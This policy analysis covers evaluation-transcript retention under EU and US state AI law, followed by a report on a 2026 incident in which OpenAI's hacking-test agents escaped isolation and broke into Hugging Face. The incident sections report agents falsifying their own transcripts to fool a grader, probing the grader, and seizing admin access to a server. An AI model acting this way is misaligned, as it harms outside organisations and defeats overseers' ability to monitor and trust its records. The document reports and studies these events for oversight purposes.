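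Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep "a detailed description of the model evaluations" and their results for at least ten years after release. It doesn't mention transcripts, so a provider could write a careful description, delete the transcripts a month later and still comply with the measure's wording.

Providers could argue that the duty to supply more samples on request implies a duty to keep them, since the first duty would otherwise be meaningless. That reading seems fair while the AI Office is reviewing a new report, but much weaker four years later, because the Code doesn't say how long a provider must be able to meet such requests. The glossary comes closer to a duty to keep records. Its list of ways to show that results are reproducible includes giving the AI Office evaluation data, code and details of the computing environment. But these are examples, and a provider can rely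 on others, such as public tools or a successful repeat by a third party.

Storage costs don't justify the gap. A million tokens of text take up about 4 MB, so 4,500 transcripts of that length would need 18 GB, which fits on a phone. Security is a better reason to limit what providers keep, because transcripts of a model designing viruses are dangerous to hold, but the provider already has to protect the model that wrote them.

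The same measure requires providers to "keep track of" their processes and key decisions, but lets them leave this information scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year period is stated before this clause and, on a natural reading, doesn't cover it. Leaving records where staff made them takes less work than copying them into a special file and is often more reliable. But the AI Office may then receive a neat account that staff wrote after the request arrived. Providers could reduce this risk by attaching the original dated messages and documents, but the Code doesn't require this.

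Under the Code, providers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without permission. This stops a company from studying the tests and training its models to pass them. The restriction also means that the evaluators may hold the only transcripts, but the Code sets no retention period for evaluators.

The Code's rules on incidents are more thoughtful. Its preamble warns that information leading up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of it, so providers need to document relevant information beforehand. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a full report must include a root-cause analysis. Measure 9.4 requires the provider to keep the information it gathered for five years. No minimum period applies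 to logs that nobody gathered, though an investigator may later find that they mattered.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission couldn't penalise providers of these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq. Mondaq also says the power to inspect company premises covers certain AI systems but not the models themselves, so the AI Office largely depends on what model providers send. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

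*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the European Commission conducts the evaluations and proceedings. The Commission can request access to a model through a programming interface, or to its source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own staff have. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the rules.

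Such access would let the Commission rerun a test whose transcripts are gone, if the model still exists. The Code requires providers to secure unreleased weights only until they publish or delete them, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a retired model.

The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, where necessary to protect the evaluation. This prevents the provider from learning the tests, but the Commission may then hold the only record of its evaluation, and the regulation doesn't specify what that record must contain. A provider that disputes the findings can see the documents that the Commission cites and has at least 21 days to reply. If the Commission kept poor transcripts, the provider would have difficulty checking the findings, as reviewers of AI developers do now.

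The Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct. Each formal request for information about that conduct restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If the Commission makes such requests, an incident on 1 March 2027 could lead to a fine as late as 2037. But if the provider finishes its incident records on the day of the incident, it has to keep them only until 2032. The Code has no clause that stops the provider from deleting records while an inquiry is open.

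### Signatories and the first requests

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. The Act still applies to any models these companies offer in the EU, but they haven't promised to keep old documentation for ten years or to supply sample transcripts. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently.

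The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, fits the earlier date. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week.

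One group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The other group went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Public accounts of the requests don't mention evaluation transcripts.

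It isn't clear when a provider can be fined for ignoring one of these requests. Mondaq reports that ignoring a request can lead to a fine, but Euractiv reports that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. This matters for evidence because a provider with weak records might prefer silence to an answer that could prove incomplete or misleading.

The requests came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient.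 The subjects Virkkunen listed closely match those of the August requests, so the formal requests may be the August ones. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Models used only inside the company

The OpenAI case has exposed a dispute over whether any of these duties cover a model its developer never releases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI identified an internal research model, which it had never placed on the market, as the main driver of its July incident. The article concludes that the Act's reporting rules may not cover that model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from testing.

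The text of the Act gives the sceptics a strong case. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider covers only those who place a model on the market. The preamble adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

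The Commission takes a broader view. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to the news site Arab48. Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code mentions development before release in its preamble, and its incident measures apply "along the entire model lifecycle". Its glossary counts a developer's own use of a model as use.

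The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that the developer later releases, because the company then becomes its provider and the Code requires evidence from the development period. The broader view is much harder to defend for a model that the developer never releases, because "before and after a model has been placed on the market" implies an eventual release.

There are two ways round this. The preamble's exception for internal processes doesn't cover uses that affect people's rights, and a model that breaks into other organisations' systems may well affect them. But a preamble can help interpret duties, not create them. The AI Office could also argue that an internal model is a version of one already on sale, since the Code treats a model's most advanced versions, and those with few safeguards, as part of the same model. This argument would depend on how the two models are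 related, and the developer holds the records that would show that. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so no court has had time to settle the question.

Even if the AI Office wins the argument, most of the Code's record-keeping duties depend on a release. The provider writes the Model Report before placing the model on the market, and both ten-year retention periods start that day. If a developer uses its most capable model only in-house for a year and then retires it, no report is ever due and neither retention period starts. Only the five-year period for incident records would work as written, and only if a serious incident had occurred.

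## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 (2024) and the first version of New York's RAISE Act (2025) would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. That requirement was stronger than the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a provider keep a description of its evaluations and delete the transcripts. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed the requirement when it rewrote the RAISE Act. The frontier AI laws that California and Illinois have passed, SB 53 and SB 315, don't include it either.

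### Tests that outsiders could repeat

*California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer also had to record the tests used in that assessment, and their results, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". It had to keep this record for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years.

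SB 1047 would have required the hypothetical developer from the first section to record what an outsider would need to repeat the test on which it reported 12%: the 300 tasks, the prompt, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the model version. The developer would have had to do this "as and when reasonably possible", so a record written months later would have been hard to justify.

The clause still left gaps. It didn't define test results, so a table of scores might have been enough. With only the scores, an outsider could have rerun the test but not checked how the developer graded the original attempts. Rerunning a test also requires the model, which the developer could have deleted the day it withdrew the model from use. The clause covered only tests "used in the assessment", so a developer that set aside its 31% result as invalid could have argued that it hadn't used those runs.

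Other parts of SB 1047 would have produced useful records. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to send the state's Attorney General an annual compliance statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, describing the materials the signer had reviewed and the testing behind the statement. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to log access times for customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. These logs would have been the nearest AI equivalent to a stock exchange's own copy of a trader's orders, although they would not have shown which tests a customer ran.

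Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses, which is not an argument against keeping test records.

### How New York lost the clause

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with almost the same clause. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The RAISE Act was clearer than California's SB 1047 about how long developers had to keep the record for models used only in-house. SB 1047 required the record before a developer used a model in-house but tied the retention period to public availability, so the period for a purely internal model was unclear. The RAISE Act counted a developer's own use as deployment, apart from uses such as training and evaluation, and required developers to keep the record for the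 length of deployment plus five years. A developer that failed to do so could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*, an earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but the version that passed did not.

In New York, the governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that legislators will amend it later. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that no law obliges the legislature to keep the promise, though no legislature has tested this. It also reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has changed about one bill in seven this way. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the agreed amendment in January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New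 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, replaces the whole 2025 article with a new one from 1 January 2027. The new article contains no duty to record tests or test results, and it drops the duty to keep the full safety protocol with the dates of every revision.

The clause may have been in force briefly. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* dates the original Act's entry into force to 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it and eight days before she signed the amendment that postponed its effective date. Nothing suggests that any developer changed its record-keeping in those eight days.

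The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), reports that the late changes were meant to bring the Act closer to California's SB 53. Matching rules are cheaper for companies to follow, and SB 53 has no clause requiring developers to keep test records. But the aim of matching California explains the rewrite better than it explains the loss of that clause. New York kept several departures from California's law, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents them as key additional protections. A duty to keep test records wouldn't have conflicted with California's law either, since a developer could have kept one set of records and complied with both.

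New York's new office might be able to restore part of the duty. It can make rules to implement the Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency. Those words seem to cover a rule requiring developers to submit details of their tests, but less clearly one requiring them to keep transcripts in their own files.

Some commentary still describes New York's law as it stood before the amendment. In July 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) listed a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the amendment had removed.

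### What the three laws require

All three laws now apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address "catastrophic risk", which covers events such as a model helping to make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

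| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Create | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same, plus an annual audit report by an outsider |
| Keep | Unredacted version of anything redacted, 5 years | Same | Same, plus the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and 5 years after |
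| Hand over | Internal-use summaries, normally every 3 months; serious incidents within 15 days | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The framework is a public document that explains how the developer judges whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. The transparency report accompanies each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish already contain far more than the laws require, and a developer might still comply with one paragraph on what Anthropic covers in 190 pages.

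Illinois also calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help readers compare scores across companies but not check them, because each summary contains only what the developer chose to include.

The only express record-keeping rule common to all three laws requires developers to keep redacted material for five years. It applies when a developer blacks out part of a document that it must publish. If Anthropic had to publish a page on virology tests and removed two scores for safety reasons, it would have to keep those scores. But if it had never put the scores in the document, the rule would not require it to keep them. Developers write their own summaries, so they largely decide how much the rule covers.

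The laws also don't specify when the five years start. If the period runs from publication, a developer that releases a model in January 2027 could discard the unredacted text in January 2032, even if the model were still widely used. Both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act avoided this by tying their periods to the life of the model.

The quarterly summaries cover models that a company uses in-house and never sells, an issue the EU hasn't settled. All three states require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from such use, so officials will at least have a dated account of what the developer believed at the time. The developer holds the evidence for that account and again has no express duty to keep it.

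Incident reports are even shorter. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the laws requires developers to preserve logs or investigate the cause, whereas the EU's Code requires them to carry out a root-cause analysis and keep the information they gather for five years. The amended RAISE Act covers fewer incidents than the original. The escape or theft of a model's weights could originally count if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, but theft now normally counts only if someone dies or is injured.

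A developer's own framework could still create a record-keeping duty. Large developers must comply with their frameworks or face a penalty, so a promise in the framework to keep every transcript for ten years would be enforceable. But a developer can leave the promise out, or remove it later and publish a justification within 30 days.

### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

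The auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks, including its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Checking for false statements may matter more than the rest of the audit, because nobody can judge whether "our model is below the danger threshold" is false without looking at the tests. The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which would seem to include evaluation transcripts. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor looked at transcripts or only at policies.

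But the auditor can review only records that still exist. Suppose the hypothetical developer releases its model in March 2028 and deletes all but its plain-prompt transcripts in April. An auditor who arrives in the autumn can't read the deleted transcripts, and the developer didn't break any record-keeping rule in the Act by deleting them.

To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer can also require the auditor to do all reading on its premises, and can limit note-taking, copying and removal of documents. Some of these limits are sensible for dangerous transcripts, but they may leave the auditor without the evidence for its own conclusions. A US company auditor must keep working papers for seven years, whereas SB 315 requires the developer to keep the audit report and doesn't mention the evidence behind it.

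The Act does require audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that US accountants use for rules that include documenting their work. Accountants wrote those rules for financial statements, so it's unclear how much of them applies to these audits. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) advises developers to write security protocols into their contracts with auditors well in advance. An auditor that wants to keep working papers should therefore raise this before signing. As a compromise, the developer could store the auditor's papers, sealed, on its own site while the auditor holds the hashes.

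The developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Because the audit covers the company rather than a single model, it isn't clear which model determines the retention period. If the wording refers to the models deployed during the audit, and the last of those retires in 2030, the developer can discard the 2028 report in 2035. If any frontier model counts, a developer that always has one deployed must keep every report indefinitely. Levi and colleagues interpret the period as the life of "the model" plus five years, without specifying which model.

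California legislators have dealt with auditors in separate bills. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 had AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 had the state approve private bodies that would certify AI models. Rules like these can improve the choice of auditor, but auditors still need records to review.

### Can Illinois officials read the whole report?

Commentators disagree about whether Illinois officials can see the unredacted audit report. The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to it. The statute supports this reading, since it requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and then to give them access to the report "with redactions, upon request".

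One clause exempts from public-records requests any unredacted version of a report "in the possession of" the state's emergency agency or the Attorney General, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have one sometimes. But the exemption doesn't give officials a right to obtain it. A developer could hand over the full report voluntarily, or the Attorney General could presumably seek it as evidence in a lawsuit, and the exemption would cover both cases.

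The wording does not appear to be a last-minute mistake, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed by a senator on 19 May, already contained it. California's SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to "the unredacted auditor's report upon request". Anyone drafting the Illinois bill from the California one would have had that phrase in front of them.

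The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, and must normally describe and justify each redaction. Officials who suspect that a company has redacted an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret can challenge the redaction, but they must do so without having read the passage. The access clause adds very little, because officials will already have received a redacted copy, though a court might read it as entitling them to a less redacted version than the public gets.

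### Penalties for false statements and missing records

In all three states, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large frontier developer may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalties apply only to large developers.

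The first version of the RAISE Act banned false or misleading statements only if the developer made them knowingly, but it expressly covered omissions. The new wording has no knowledge requirement and doesn't mention omissions, although leaving out a 31% result could well make a statement about a 12% result misleading.

An Attorney General would have difficulty proving a violation. The developer would answer that it honestly believed the tuned runs were invalid, and the transcripts that could test this might be gone. A developer that keeps thorough records gives prosecutors more evidence than one that deletes everything after a month, which is a reason to keep less. Good records also help an honest developer show that its statement was reasonable, but this incentive to keep them is weakest for the companies that most need watching.

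None of the three state laws lists failing to keep unredacted material as a ground for a civil penalty. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. New York lists the same four, and Illinois adds failing to have an audit. New York's first RAISE Act, however, allowed a fine for any breach of the section that contained the record duties.

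The penalties are also small relative to the developers' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million qualifying threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation, a maximum of at least $10 million for most covered models, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A missing test record on its own would rarely have met that condition.

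### Federal proposals

Congress could replace much of this state law. In July 2026 DLA Piper described a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" from one federal legislator in each party. Under the draft, the government would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would hire them as auditors. Congress could also let a federal agency decide, through licensing, what auditors must document and keep, much as the PCAOB does for accounting firms. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

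The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. His administration has also strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

A federal law could displace the state duties in two ways. First, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a preempting law with no record-keeping rules would remove even the five-year duty to keep redacted material. Second, all three states let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, but Illinois can allow it for the whole Act if the federal rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports. None of the conditions mentions record-keeping, so unless the state's emergency agency treats retention as part of an equivalent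 audit, a developer could switch to the federal rule and no longer have to keep its audit reports.

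## The records behind the investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a separate copy of a model with its own task, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through an internal software server and about 700 that joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its tests on 20 July.

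Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them work at its offices while its own investigation was under way. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

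### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators planned a two-day visit. It became three visits over six days, because the records that OpenAI first supplied were incomplete.

| Visit | Records supplied | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; part of the agents' messages, then a full copy late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
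| 5 and 6 August | Mostly the same records, with explanations of how OpenAI had chosen them | A better account, but the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
| 15 and 16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | Most of the published findings |

By the end, the investigators' main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and it held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

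OpenAI set the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. That scope left out the message boards that agents had improvised during training since May, and the days after 13 July, up to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but couldn't test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

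### How the investigators found the gaps

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Nobody could tell from those transcripts how many others were missing. But every message on the board had an author, so the investigators could pick messages at random and look for the transcript in which each was written.

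After the second visit, they reported that they could identify who wrote only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched harder and identified the writers of 6. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had earlier chosen not to assemble a fuller set of transcripts because of the time it would take, but it now did so with a simple text search for agents that had used the board.

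Using the larger set, the investigators sampled 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the true figure could still be about 95.3%, so this sample alone doesn't quite support "well over". The transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because some stop early and test environments sometimes reset and wiped recent work.

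The message board largely served as a run register because it listed events independently of the transcripts. It would not show an agent that took part without using it, and the investigators found some communication elsewhere. Agents had also gained administrator access to the board's server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents deleted or edited much, but they can't rule it out.

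The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the time of every action soon enough. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Errors like these can put events in the wrong order. One agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed, which the investigators think is probably a mistake in the data.

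### Transcripts that the agents falsified

Roughly 7% of the transcripts contain false entries that the agents created. In the earlier cases, people falsified records about medicines, audits or earthquakes, but here the system under test falsified the record of its own test. Hashing the transcripts or lodging them with an outside witness would have preserved the false entries without exposing them, because they were false when written.

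The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The false entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents' preparations were visible elsewhere in the same transcripts, and they often stated their aim explicitly in their recorded reasoning, which they seem not to have tried to alter. A developer that kept only the actions, without the reasoning, would have had a harder time finding the false entries.

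Even so, the investigators learned about the successful falsification only on their third visit, after an earlier automated search for deception had missed it. A later search found at least 96 affected transcripts but missed at least one they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They reason that agents capable of hiding it completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind. This seems sensible, but a log that the agents couldn't reach would be stronger evidence.

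OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both accounts might be true if the monitors read some other log, though the investigators assumed that a grader checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs. The investigators also give a count and examples, so their account deserves more weight until OpenAI explains which logs it means.

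### More than anyone could read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was three million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for each transcript and nearly 100 working years for all of them. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

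The agents that did the reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

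The investigators checked samples by hand but still had to rely heavily on the model. Another team could repeat the work with a different model and compare the results, but only if OpenAI, which holds the full transcripts, agreed to share them. The published report contains only short extracts.

### Records that OpenAI did not control

Hugging Face could investigate without OpenAI's files. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered a set of the agents' own logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over, and matched them with the logs of its own platform. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

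Hugging Face's records didn't show whose agents carried out the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company hadn't determined which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

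OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing details. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. Financial supervisors match a broker's order with an exchange's copy in much the same way.

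The transcripts also support Hugging Face's statement that the attack ended on 13 July, when it cut off the agents' access. An agent that falsified its transcript at OpenAI would not have changed Hugging Face's platform logs, so comparing the two action by action would be a strong test of the transcripts.

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, which fits the five customer datasets the agents opened. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face knew mostly what the agents did, but the investigators could also read the agents' reasoning and messages, which are better evidence of motive. OpenAI also had the reasoning, but it still describes the attack in its report as an attempt to steal solutions.

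### What the investigators left open

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

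Some smaller questions remain unanswered for lack of records. Many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, sharply reducing the attack, and the investigators don't know why. A log of when staff or software ended each run might have explained it.

The limits on scope matter most for decisions that OpenAI's staff made before the attack, for which the public has only the company's account. According to OpenAI's report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the affected server offline on 5 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The report says that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it does not give the staff's reasons for letting the test continue.

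OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

### The terms of access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, which paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it trained and used the research model, and part of a method for estimating lost activity. The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, and readers have to trust them on this.

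These terms are easy to criticise, since the company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could cut the text. METR had itself proposed much broader access in late July, just before the first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR said a thorough investigation would need:

| METR's list | What the investigators had |
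|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

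METR also wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth, and accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggested that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and this investigation fits that description.

The investigators respond to criticism of the terms by saying that OpenAI was forthcoming. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, invited them back twice, and helped show that its own first selection was inadequate. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. But they also admit they worried that the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though its influence is hard to measure. They still stand by their conclusions.

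The investigators' answer is convincing for the questions they were allowed to ask, because they could measure how much evidence was missing and published the result. Their answer does much less to justify the choice of questions. The most useful extra access would probably have been to the research model and its training records, which are relevant to whether OpenAI's fixes will work.

### Records that the law required

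AI laws in force in July 2026 did not clearly require OpenAI to create or keep most of this evidence. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and California's did not require developers to preserve logs.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, came closer:

| Evidence | What the Code called for |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol | A description of the evaluations and some samples, but not expressly the full set |
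| Transcripts of the research model | The same at most, and it is disputed whether EU duties reach a model used only in-house |
| The agents' message board | Nothing beforehand; five years for information gathered about a serious incident |
| Staff decisions in June and July | An account of key decisions on risk, for no stated period |
| The research model itself | No duty to keep it |

General law gave the records some protection once the companies started investigating. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Anyone who then destroyed transcripts to obstruct a federal inquiry would have risked prosecution under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. US courts can also penalise a company that loses electronic evidence after it should have foreseen a lawsuit. But neither rule would have covered a routine deletion before anyone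 at OpenAI suspected a connection, which OpenAI discovered a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI evidently keeps far more records than the law requires, since its report describes searching millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. The message board survived more by luck, because OpenAI had never meant it to exist. On 20 July, OpenAI staff shut down the parts of the server that agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised systems, including their storage. They copied the board the same day. If they had wiped the storage first, the investigators would have lost their best way to discover that most of the transcripts were missing.

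## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The outside investigators at OpenAI could measure how much evidence they lacked because the agents' message board was a second record of the same events. No AI law clearly required OpenAI to keep one. The older rules for medicines, securities and audits generally do more to make gaps visible:

| Rules | What must exist | When it becomes fixed | Protection against alteration | Minimum retention | Who can demand it | Penalty if it is missing |
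|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
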